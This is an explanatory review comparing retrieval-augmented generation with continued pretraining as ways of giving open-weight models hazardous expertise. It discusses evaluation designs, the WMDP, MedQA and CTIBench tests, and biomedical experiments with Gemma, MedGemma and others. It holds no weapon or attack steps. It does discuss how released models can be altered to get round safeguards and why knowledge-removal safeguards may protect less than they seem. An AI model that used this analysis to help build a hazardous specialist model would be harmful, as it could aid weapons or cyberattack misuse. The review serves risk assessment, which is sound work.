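# Retrieval or Continued Pretraining: Which Gives Open Models Hazardous Expertise?

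## What retrieval and continued pretraining do

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Two methods can make such a model more like a specialist. Continued pretraining trains the model further on a large body of text from one field, so that its parameters store part of the field's knowledge. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), leaves the parameters unchanged. Software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Hospitals and companies use both methods for ordinary purposes, but either might give an open model hazardous expertise if the text is relevant to weapons or cyberattacks.

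Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so it matters especially whether retrieval or continued pretraining gives it more hazardous expertise, and what training still adds for someone who already has retrieval. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it or add a filter when a problem appears. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on open-weight AI, warns that nobody can contain an open-weight model after release and that others can alter it to get round its safeguards. Open-weight models are also capable. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

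Before release, an assessor has to test the model as other people may later change it, but there are far too many possible changes to test them all. If a search tool already supplies nearly everything that further training could, testing the model with good search covers most of the risk, and a safeguard that keeps knowledge out of the parameters protects less than it seems to. If training adds a lot on top of search, an assessment that only tests the model with search will underestimate how capable people can make it.

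### Continued pretraining

Pretraining, the stage that produces a language model in the first place, is practice at guessing what comes next. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Formally, it minimises

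−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the sum, over all positions t in the text, of how surprising each token was given the ones before it.

Continued pretraining keeps this objective but uses the field's own literature as the training text. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, describe it as a direct continuation of pretraining, in which a saved copy of the finished model is trained further to predict the next token. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers. The amount of text is large by most standards but small compared with the original pretraining. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, used 5.1 billion tokens of cybersecurity text to adapt Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with eight billion parameters.

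The main danger of continued pretraining is forgetting, because every adjustment that fits the parameters to the new text can damage what they already store. Developers have two controls over this, and the first is the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Ovadia and colleagues note that continued pretraining usually needs a much lower rate than pretraining did. But at a low rate, the model also learns less from the new text. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) found that raising the rate again at the start of the new phase and then letting it decay helped models adapt to new text, while a lower peak reduced forgetting.

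The second control is replay, which means mixing earlier or general text into the new material. Ibrahim and colleagues replayed 5% of old text when the new data was more English web text, and 25% when it was German. With replay and the learning-rate schedule combined, their models matched ones retrained from scratch on all the old and new data.

*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026), a project that built an eight-billion-parameter security model, was cautious on both counts, mixing in general educational text at a ratio of 30% and holding the learning rate at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Even careful training can weaken a model's general knowledge. Kassianik and colleagues' model scored 59.3% on MMLU, a broad test of such knowledge, while the original scored 61.7%. A small gain from continued pretraining, in turn, may mean only that the learning rate was too low or the corpus too small.

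Two other kinds of further training often follow continued pretraining. Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of a request and a good response. Reinforcement learning and related methods push the model towards responses that people prefer or that an automatic check scores highly. Ovadia and colleagues argue that both mostly shape how a model responds and do not necessarily teach it new facts. After continued pretraining, for example, Suryanto and colleagues tuned their model on about 266,000 security conversations together with general instruction data, and then trained it on preferences. Comparing the finished model with the general model it came from therefore measures the combined effect of all three stages. A "specialised model" here is any model adapted to one field by continued pretraining, by other further training, or by both. The "base model" is the general model before any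 of that training.

### Retrieval

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to prepare documents for retrieval. The operator converts them to plain text and splits them into short passages, because a model can take in only so much text at once. The software then has to find the passages relevant to a given question, and there are two common ways to do this.

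Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight than common ones. It is fast and works well for exact names, but it misses passages that make the same point in other words. Embedding search can find such passages. A separate, smaller neural network turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same network turns the question into a vector, and the software compares it with the stored ones, often by dot product, and keeps the K closest passages. Some systems run both searches and merge the results. Many also re-rank the candidates and drop the weaker ones, since irrelevant text in the prompt can make the model's answers worse.

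Finally, the software places the surviving passages, b₁…b_K, before the question, q, and the model answers the combined text as it would any other prompt. The model works open-book when it has this reference text and closed-book when it doesn't.

Retrieval's weak point is the search. For *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, the paper that introduced the medical test MedQA, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 18 medical textbooks and asked two doctors whether the books contained enough evidence to answer a sample of 100 US exam questions. The books had enough for 88, but when the doctors looked at the top 25 paragraphs from a keyword search, they found complete evidence for only 24% of questions, partial evidence for 8%, and nothing useful for the rest. Many exam questions describe a patient's symptoms and then ask for the treatment. A search on the symptoms may find the disease, but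 the page on its treatment shares few words with the question.

Better search narrows this gap. Gao and colleagues describe systems that rewrite the question before searching, or that search several times and use each result to frame the next query. *CTIFoundry* (2026) reports that by August 2026 such multi-step search had become the dominant way industry used language models in threat intelligence, the branch of security that studies attackers and their methods. A low open-book score can still mean that the search missed the right documents or that the model could not use what it got. Experimenters separate these causes with oracle retrieval, a test condition in which they give the model the right documents.

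### Four conditions and the remaining gain

Testing the base model and the specialised model, each closed-book and with the same retrieval, gives four scores. Much published work on specialised models reports only the two closed-book scores. The difference between them, the closed-book gain, shows how much knowledge the extra training put into the parameters, but not how much of it needed to be there rather than retrieved.

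The remaining gain, which is the specialised model's score with retrieval minus the base model's score with the same retrieval, is a better measure than the closed-book gain. Anyone who has gathered enough of a field's literature to train a model on it can also search it, so the specialised model should be compared with a base model that has retrieval. The closed-book comparison uses a base model without retrieval, which no sensible user would choose.

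Ovadia and colleagues published all four scores for several small models, which they trained on Wikipedia articles and tested on academic subjects from MMLU. Three of their results, from tests without worked examples in the prompt, show how much the two gains can differ.

| Test and model | Base, closed-book | Base, retrieval | Specialised, closed-book | Specialised, retrieval | Closed-book gain | Remaining gain |
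|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy, Mistral 7B | 55.6% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 65.9% | +1.4 | −2.2 |
| Anatomy, Llama 2 7B | 39.3% | 48.9% | 43.0% | 48.9% | +3.7 | 0.0 |
| Astronomy, Llama 2 7B | 40.1% | 46.7% | 48.7% | 52.0% | +8.6 | +5.3 |

In all three rows, training improved closed-book scores. Once retrieval was available, training lowered scores slightly in the first row, added nothing in the second, and kept more than half its benefit in the third. These are old models and an encyclopaedia is not a specialist literature, so the figures don't predict how current models would do with specialist material. They are also noisy, since the anatomy test has only 135 questions and a 2.2-point difference is three questions.

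The remaining gain depends on how well the search works. If the search returns nothing useful, both models are in effect working closed-book, and the remaining gain moves back towards the closed-book gain. A study with poor retrieval can therefore make further training look more valuable than it would be to a user with a good search tool.

### What the tests measure

All of these findings rest on scores, many of them from three tests. One is the US part of MedQA, which takes its questions from real and mock licensing exams for doctors. Its test set has 1,273 four-option questions. In Jin and colleagues' sample, 98% of questions described a patient and asked for something like a diagnosis or a treatment, so the test requires inference as well as recall.

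When MedQA appeared, the best system scored 36.7%, against 25% for blind guessing. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports 94.7% for the two best of fourteen current models and 91.9% for Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters. Its reference score for human experts is 87%. A base model that starts at 91.9% can gain at most 8.1 points from training and retrieval together, and a remaining gain near zero may mean only that the test has no hard questions left.

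Nananukul and Kejriwal also withheld the answer choices on MedQA and two other medical tests and had a separate model grade the free-text answers. Mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two medically specialised models fell the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Specialised training may partly teach a model to recognise the right option, in which case multiple-choice gains overstate what it has learned. The evidence is thin, because both models come from one developer and two general models lost the most on one of the three tests.

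Leaked test questions may also inflate scores. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer choices alone, and models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct. Most correct answers were to other questions, so memorization does not explain most of the scores. But a search index or a training corpus from the open web may well contain test questions, which would raise scores without adding expertise.

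A direct test of hazardous knowledge would be dangerous to publish, so researchers use a hazard proxy, which tests knowledge that is related to weapons or attacks but that experts have judged safe to release. The best-known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its multiple-choice questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, by coincidence also has 1,273 public questions.

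Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, then used them to check whether WMDP-Bio is a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after a procedure meant to erase the knowledge. This supports using WMDP-Bio as a proxy, though only for facts in multiple-choice form.

A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse when it has no documents to consult, but the score doesn't show what the model could do with the right papers in its prompt. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

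WMDP-Bio also has a simpler flaw, which is that many answers can be guessed without seeing the question. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three models given only the answer choices scored between 50% and 55%. All three models guessed correctly on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the test.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models shown only the answer options sometimes infer the missing question, which takes knowledge, unlike picking the longest option. Subtracting one score from another removes the inflation from guessing only if both scores are inflated equally, and further training on text that resembles the test could easily make a model better at guessing without improving its knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also report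 results on the 868 questions that remain after they drop the guessable ones.

CTIBench, the third test, covers threat intelligence. Kassianik and colleagues used two of its tasks. One is a set of 2,500 multiple-choice questions on security frameworks, standards and regulations. In the other, root cause mapping, the model matches a record of a software vulnerability to an entry in a public catalogue of weakness types. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a review of AI for incident response, lists further tasks, including rating a vulnerability's severity and attributing an incident to a particular group of attackers. These tasks are mostly defensive analysts' work, and a model could do them well without being able to break into anything. Nearly all published scores in this field are closed-book. *CTIFoundry* counts only one threat-intelligence test, CTIConnect, that gives models access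 to the field's knowledge sources, so the retrieval half of the four-way comparison is missing for most security models.

Practical expertise includes a lot that none of these tests measures. Someone working at a laboratory bench or inside an unfamiliar network has no list of options to choose from. They have to decide what to try, notice when it fails, and find out why. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down, and neither a training corpus nor a document collection can supply the parts nobody has written down. Measuring this kind of expertise requires studies of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

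## Why the two methods can give different answers

Further training can raise a model's closed-book score a lot and its open-book score only a little. A simple formula shows why. Let r be the chance that the search finds the passage a question needs, u the chance that the model answers correctly with that passage in the prompt, and p the chance that it answers correctly without it. Accuracy with retrieval is then

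r·u + (1 − r)·p.

Closed-book accuracy is just p, because there is no search.

In an invented example, r = 0.6, u = 0.9 and p = 0.45. The base model scores 45% closed-book and 0.54 + 0.18 = 72% with retrieval. If continued pretraining raises p to 0.55 and changes nothing else, the closed-book score rises by 10 points, but the score with retrieval rises by only 4, to 0.54 + 0.22 = 76%. The gain is smaller with retrieval because the extra training makes no difference on the 60% of questions where the model already has the passage in its prompt.

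If training changes only p, the gain that remains with search is always (1 − r) times the closed-book gain. With a search that finds the right passage 90% of the time, the same training would add 1 point, and with a perfect search it would add nothing. If real systems followed this formula, an evaluator with a good enough search tool could ignore further training, but they depart from it in ways that affect that conclusion.

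### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that a failed search does no harm. In *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B on two IBM technical books published after the model's training data ended. They scored each answer by the percentage of the reference answer's words that it contained. On questions where the search had failed, one of their trained models scored 72.3 with no passages and 68.0 with the irrelevant passages in its prompt. So irrelevant passages can push p below its closed-book value. Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but it also adds irrelevant ones. In *Read the Docs Before Rewriting*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on a Chinese securities exam peaked at six passages and then fell.

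The formula also assumes that search is equally likely to fail on every question. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that retrieval systems, like models on their own, do somewhat worse on facts that few documents mention. If the search misses the same obscure facts that the base model lacks, training that fills those gaps helps more than the formula predicts.

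The biggest omission is that training may change r and u as well as p. A specialised model may write better search queries, which raises r, or make better use of what the search returns, which raises u. In the invented example, one extra point of p adds 0.4 points to accuracy with retrieval, one extra point of r adds 0.45, and one extra point of u adds 0.6. A closed-book test measures only p, so it would miss any changes in r or u.

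### Why training learns rare facts poorly

Even raising p is difficult. Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the count went from 10 to 10,000. To check that the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model with and without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so BLOOM's low accuracy on rare facts can't be explained just by those questions being harder.

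The training objective partly explains this, because it weights every token equally and the tokens that carry a fact are a tiny part of the total. A sentence that appears once shifts the parameters slightly, and only towards reproducing its own wording. Training a model to produce B after A also does not reliably teach it to produce A after B, a failure that researchers call the reversal curse.

Training a model on the same text many times mostly teaches it the wording. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's commercial training services to teach five models new facts as questions and answers. After 30 passes, OpenAI's models reproduced the training answers almost perfectly, but average accuracy on reworded and derived questions was 37% across the five models. Training on how much invented people weighed did not improve any model's answers about which of two people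 was heavier. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) also describes this weakness in continued pretraining on raw documents, which often produces shallow memorisation without effective recall.

Current models store far more than BLOOM did, and they more often have trouble with recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in its original context, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not directly recall. The best models stored rare facts only slightly less often than popular ones, but their recall of rare facts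 was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

A passage in the prompt can supply information that a model fails to recall, without any further training. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, then let them search either new text or text from their own training data. For models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, searching the training data gave 72–92% of the benefit of searching new text, as measured by the probability the models assigned to correct answers. Retrieval can therefore help even with documents a model was trained on. Wikipedia is relatively easy for models to store, though, because developers tend to favour it in training data. A specialist paper that appears once on the web may never have reached the parameters in a usable form.

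### Restating facts in many forms

A model that learns a fact badly from one wording should learn it better from many. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that extra paraphrases helped small models learn recent news. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, starting with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 to list the people, places and concepts in each document, then to write new passages about how pairs and triples of them were related. They trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount.

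Closed-book accuracy on 4,609 questions about the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original text alone made the model worse, and plain paraphrasing helped much less as the amount of text grew. Variety in content mattered as well as variety in wording.

Yang and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which knowledge is a set of links between things. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, training on the original text teaches those two links but not the link from A to C. A synthetic passage about A and C spells it out. After t rounds of writing, the share of links that the model has learned is roughly

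d + C·(1 − Σ μ(k)·(1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

Here d is the share of links already in the source, C is the further share that a chain of existing links can supply, and μ(k) is the proportion of pairs that fill in at rate aₖ. Some pairs fill in quickly and others slowly, so learning is fast at first, then slows and levels off. The curve closely fitted the measured accuracy.

With retrieval, the base model scored 60.35% and the specialised model 62.60%, so training added 2.25 points, compared with almost 17 closed-book. The search returned at least one passage from the right article for 99.63% of questions. With r that high, the formula predicts that the rise in p would add less than a tenth of a point, so most of the 2.25 points probably came from better use of the passages. Some may still have come from p, because a passage from the right article isn't always the one needed to answer the question. GPT-4,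 a better general model, scored 86.09% with the whole article in its prompt, a far larger gain than training gave.

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) obtained larger remaining gains with a newer method. They found that older methods, including Yang and colleagues', levelled off below retrieval however much text they generated. Their own method mixed synthetic questions and answers with synthetic documents in equal parts. To generate the documents, they built on the method from *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), in which a model devises study strategies for a document and then applies each one to produce a new text. Without any search, the trained models beat retrieval in five of six settings, and adding retrieval improved them further.

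| Study and test material | Model | Base, retrieval | Specialised, closed-book | Specialised, retrieval | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, stories and articles | Llama 3 8B | 60.35% | 56.22% | 62.60% | +2.25 |
| Han and colleagues, stories and articles | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% | +4.4 |
| Han and colleagues, stories and articles | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% | +4.4 |
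| Han and colleagues, clinical documents | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% | +10.3 |
| Han and colleagues, clinical documents | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% | +8.6 |
| Han and colleagues, financial reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% | +6.3 |
| Han and colleagues, financial reports | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% | +1.4 |

The gains on clinical documents are large enough to matter to an evaluator, but two things make them hard to interpret. Han and colleagues don't report how often their search found the right passage, so a better search might have reduced the gain. Their training also gave the models practice at answering questions with explanations. In a separate experiment, synthetic questions about clinical documents made training on the stories more effective, although the subjects are unrelated. Some of the remaining gain may therefore come from practice that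 harmless material could provide just as well.

These tests also give training an advantage that it might not have in a test of hazardous biology. They cover the contents of particular documents, most of which appeared little or not at all in the base models' pretraining data. Biology literature overlaps heavily with textbooks and papers already in a base model's pretraining data, so training has less to add.

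### Training that improves the search

Wang and colleagues used continued pretraining to improve r. A model that rewrites queries before the search has to use the words that appear in the field's documents. In one of their examples, the user writes "my wife and I" where the regulation refers to immediate family members. They therefore trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the field's documents and used it only to rewrite queries. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, generated the answers from the retrieved passages without this training.

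On the securities exam, accuracy was 42.8% with an untrained rewriter, 48.9% after the rewriter's continued pretraining, and 62.2% after it was also trained on examples of good rewrites. On PubMedQA, a test built from biomedical research papers, the fully trained rewriter scored 71.1%, against 68.3% for a search without rewriting. The answering model stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the passages it received.

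Closed-book tests showed almost none of this. Continued pretraining moved a 14-billion-parameter model from 19.6% to 20.3% on the securities exam without retrieval, and GPT-4o-mini from 20.1% to 19.8%. An evaluator who saw only those scores would conclude that the training had no effect, even though similar training added six points to the score of a system with search.

But someone with a stronger general model may not need this kind of training. GPT-4o reached 61.7% as a rewriter with a few examples in its prompt and no training on the field, almost the same as the specialised small model. The trained rewriter also struggled with questions that needed evidence from several documents.

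### Training that improves reading and covers for failed searches

Bhushan and colleagues report separate scores for questions where the search succeeded and where it failed, so readers can see changes in u and p directly. They counted a search as successful if it returned any passage from the right chapter. They trained their model on questions and answers rather than by continued pretraining, so the study shows how stored knowledge and retrieval can work together, but not how much continued pretraining alone would add. The scores below are for the first book, with retrieved passages in the prompt.

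| Model | Search failed | Search succeeded | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.7 | 76.1 | 68.9 |
| Plain training on questions and answers | 68.0 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| Training with varied answers and passages | 73.4 | 80.3 | 77.6 |

Plain training made the model much better when the search failed and much worse when the search succeeded. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the remaining gain was slightly below zero even though the model had clearly learned something from the book.

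The more successful method differed mainly in giving the model several differently worded answers to each question, and in mixing examples that had useful passages with examples that had only irrelevant ones. The model could then learn when to rely on the prompt and when to ignore it. With a single answer per question, the overall score fell from 77.6 to 72.0. In another test, Bhushan and colleagues always paired questions from some chapters with useful passages and questions from the others with irrelevant ones. The resulting model recalled the first group of chapters poorly when the search failed, and made poor use of useful passages about the second group.

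The reported averages imply that the search succeeded on about 61% of questions, close to the r = 0.6 of the invented example. Of the 8.7-point remaining gain, about 6.1 points came from questions where the search failed and 2.6 from questions where it succeeded. A better search would shrink the 6.1-point part. The gain may also be overstated, because Bhushan and colleagues drew training and test questions at random from the same generated set, so some test questions could be near copies of training questions. The same method gave no improvement on a small set of questions about Wikipedia, which the base model had probably already seen.

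*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) supports combining the two methods. It compares storing retrieved documents in a model's parameters with putting them in its prompt. Storing them in the parameters did not consistently beat putting them in the prompt, but doing both gave the best results. Storing them in the parameters also made the model more robust to irrelevant passages. The parameters seemed to capture a document's general meaning better than its exact evidence, which may be why a model trained on a text still benefits from having it in the prompt.

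### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Every method here starts from existing text. Wang and colleagues note that their trained rewriter is of limited use where documents are scarce. Synthetic training text can make a small corpus hundreds of times larger, but Yang and colleagues say that their method rearranges the knowledge in the source without creating any. In their mathematical model, learning levels off once the synthetic text has covered every link that the source implies.

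A model may still reach a conclusion that no single document states by combining two published findings, whether they are in its parameters or its prompt. But neither method supplies unwritten tacit knowledge, which OpenAI and others test separately. For a question that depends on such knowledge, r is zero, and p can rise only as far as the model can work out the answer from written sources.

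## Experiments that cross both methods on one biomedical model

Few studies have published biomedical test scores for a model with neither method, with each alone, and with both, and two that have disagree about which method works. Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval helped much more than continued pretraining, and that training usually added nothing once a model had retrieval. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found that retrieval made no reliable difference, and that a medically trained model stayed ahead with or without it.

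The two experiments used different questions, documents, search tools and kinds of training. Other crossed experiments change fewer of these at once, and suggest that much of the disagreement comes from whether a search on the question can find its answer. The medical model in Buskila's study got its medical training mostly from exam questions, so the result is weak evidence about continued pretraining on a field's literature.

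### Short factual questions

Ovadia and colleagues chose subjects from the MMLU test whose questions are short and depend more on facts than on reasoning. They collected Wikipedia articles on each subject and used them both to train the models and as the collection to search. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Orca 2 7B, an instruction-tuned relative of Llama 2, for up to five passes over the text.

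Two of the subjects, anatomy and college biology, are biomedical. They give 12 comparisons across the three models, each tested with and without worked examples in the prompt. On average, retrieval raised the base model's score by 7.4 points and training raised it by 1.6. The remaining gain averaged −0.9 points and was above zero in only two of the 12 comparisons.

These figures slightly overstate the benefit of retrieval, because Ovadia and colleagues tried one to five passages per question and reported the best of the five scores for the base model. Mistral 7B's anatomy score ranged from 61.5% with one passage to 68.1% with two, and for most subjects they found no pattern that would let a user pick the best number of passages in advance. Still, even 61.5% is well above the 57.0% achieved with training.

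The models had probably been trained on Wikipedia's anatomy articles, so Ovadia and colleagues also tested them on knowledge that was certainly new. They used 910 questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote the questions from the Wikipedia passages that the search could return, so every question had a passage that answered it. For one version of each model, they added ten paraphrases of each passage to the training text.

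| Model | Base, closed-book | Base, retrieval | Trained on articles, closed-book | Trained on articles, retrieval | Trained with paraphrases, closed-book | Trained with paraphrases, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 32.6% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 82.0% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

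Closed-book accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases in the training data. But when both used retrieval, every trained model did worse than its base model. The loss was between 4.5 and 6.5 points in five of the six cases, and 25.9 points for Llama 2 trained on the articles alone. Training did not change the separate embedding model used for search, so the trained models must have become worse at using the passages they received.

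Forgetting probably caused the losses in the 2023 experiment. The training that Ovadia and colleagues describe includes no replay of general text and no instruction tuning afterwards. Han and colleagues, whose trained models did improve with retrieval, replayed general web text at a ratio of 10% and mixed in questions with explained answers. The losses may therefore come from crude training, and they don't show that training has to interfere with retrieval.

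### Licensing-exam questions

Buskila compared Google's Gemma 3 4B, a general open-weight model, with MedGemma 4B, its medical version. Both were compressed to about four bits per parameter, which lets them run on modest hardware but makes them somewhat less accurate. In each condition, each model answered all 1,273 MedQA test questions three times, and Buskila took the majority answer.

| | Closed-book | With retrieval | Effect of retrieval |
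|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | +0.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | −1.9 |
| MedGemma's lead, from unrounded scores | +6.8 | +4.1 | |

The remaining gain of 4.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). If the models were equally good, a gap this large would turn up in about one in 200 such tests. Neither effect of retrieval was statistically significant, so the apparent fall in MedGemma's lead from 6.8 points to 4.1 may be due to chance.

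Retrieval changed many answers, even though the averages barely moved. With passages, Gemma correctly answered 156 questions it had missed without them, but missed 145 it had got right. Together, these questions make up nearly a quarter of the exam. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed more than 99% of the time, so random variation between runs can't explain the changes.

All the passages came from the explanations attached to MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The software searched with the question and its four options, dropped poor matches, and put up to three passages in the prompt. It found at least one passage for 96% of prompts. But a passage can resemble a question without answering it, and Buskila did not measure how often the search returned the information needed to answer the question.

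### Conclusions drawn from many studies

Both of these experiments used multiple-choice questions. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) set a task closer to research. It asked models to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, each of which pools the results of earlier studies on one question. The models included general and medical versions of Gemma with 27 billion parameters. Three other models graded each answer from 0 to 5 against the published conclusion.

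In the closed-book conditions, a model saw only the meta-analysis's title. It either answered directly or broke the title into smaller questions, answered those, and revised a draft. For oracle retrieval, Ha and colleagues supplied the abstracts of all the studies the meta-analysis pooled, typically about 11. For ordinary retrieval, the software searched 25,000 abstracts and returned five or ten for each query. Of the 25,000, 2,250 belonged to the 81 meta-analyses and the rest were random.

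| Condition | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, direct answer | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Title only, step by step | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Oracle retrieval | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Search, five abstracts per query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Search, ten abstracts per query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |

Ha and colleagues conclude that documents largely cancel the advantage of medical training. Their statistical support comes from oracle retrieval, where MedGemma's lead of 0.14 fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). That result is compatible with no lead, but also with a lead about a third as large as the one without documents. Nine human annotators graded a sample of 20 meta-analyses and gave MedGemma similar leads, 0.43 without documents and 0.15 with oracle retrieval, but the sample was too small for either to be significant.

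MedGemma kept about three-quarters of its lead when an ordinary search returned five abstracts per query, and less than half when it returned ten. The claim that retrieval cancels the lead therefore depends on ideal search. Ha and colleagues did not test the lead for significance in either case, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the difference between five and ten abstracts may be noise.

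Medical training might help more with ordinary search for two reasons. The models wrote the smaller questions used as search queries, and MedGemma may have written better ones. It may also have filled in from memory when the search missed a study. Oracle retrieval removes both advantages, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. An assessor would want to know which matters, because better search would remove the need for either.

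Two features of the test favor retrieval. Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions a model classified as inferable from the abstracts alone. Also, most of the irrelevant abstracts were random, which made them easier for a search tool to separate from the relevant ones than irrelevant abstracts on the same subject would have been.

In a final condition, the models received the right abstracts with all the findings reversed. Gemma scored 0.98 and MedGemma 1.00, both worse than with no documents, because the models turned the false findings into fluent false conclusions. MedGemma's medical training did not help it detect the reversals. When a model follows its documents this closely, its answer depends less on the knowledge in its parameters and can be no more reliable than the documents.

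### How Google trained MedGemma

Buskila and Ha et al. both treat the difference between Gemma and MedGemma as the effect of medical training. But very little of that training was continued pretraining on medical text, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025).

Google did no continued pretraining on the 27-billion-parameter text model. It changed only the later stages of training, starting with distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce a larger model's answers, including the probabilities the larger model gave each possible next token. Distillation used about 400,000 medical questions. Roughly half came from seven existing question sets, and a large model generated the rest by imitating them. Google also lists the existing sets as material for reinforcement learning.

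Google continued pretraining the four-billion-parameter model to teach it to work with medical images. It mixed images paired with captions or reports into the original general data, at a weight of 10%. It added no text-only medical data at this stage, reasoning that Gemma 3's original training mixture was already large and general.

Most of the text that Google did add consists of exam questions, with 182,806 from MedMCQA and 9,275 from MedQA's training set. MedGemma had therefore trained on questions from the same source as Buskila's test. It had also trained on the question set whose explanations made up Buskila's search collection, which may be why the passages did not help it. Buskila similarly suggests that MedGemma had already learned much of the textbook knowledge in those explanations.

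Some of MedGemma's lead on MedQA could therefore come from skill at this kind of exam. *MedMeta* is better evidence that the training had a broader effect, since the question sets contain no practice at writing meta-analysis conclusions. Distillation can also pass on facts from the larger model. Still, neither experiment shows what a model would gain from training on a field's papers, which is what someone building a hazardous specialist would most likely try first.

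### Whether a search can find the answer

Buskila lists several possible reasons why retrieval didn't help: the exam questions need reasoning, the collection may have been a poor match for them, and a model with four billion parameters may struggle to combine three new passages with a hard question. Comparing this study with the one by Ovadia and colleagues can't show which explanation is correct, because the models and their training also differ.

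It is better to test the same two models on both exam questions and questions that a paper answers directly. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 2 70B and MEDITRON 70B, a medical model built from Llama 2. For each question, the software retrieved 32 passages from a collection of about 54 million, taken from research abstracts, medical textbooks, a clinical reference work and Wikipedia. Subtracting Llama 2's scores from MEDITRON's gives the two gains.

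| Test | Source of questions | Closed-book gain | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | Exams | +7.5 | +10.8 |
| MedQA | Exams | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| MedMCQA | Exams | +4.1 | +9.6 |
| PubMedQA | Research papers | +11.2 | +6.0 |
| BioASQ | Research papers | +7.3 | +2.9 |

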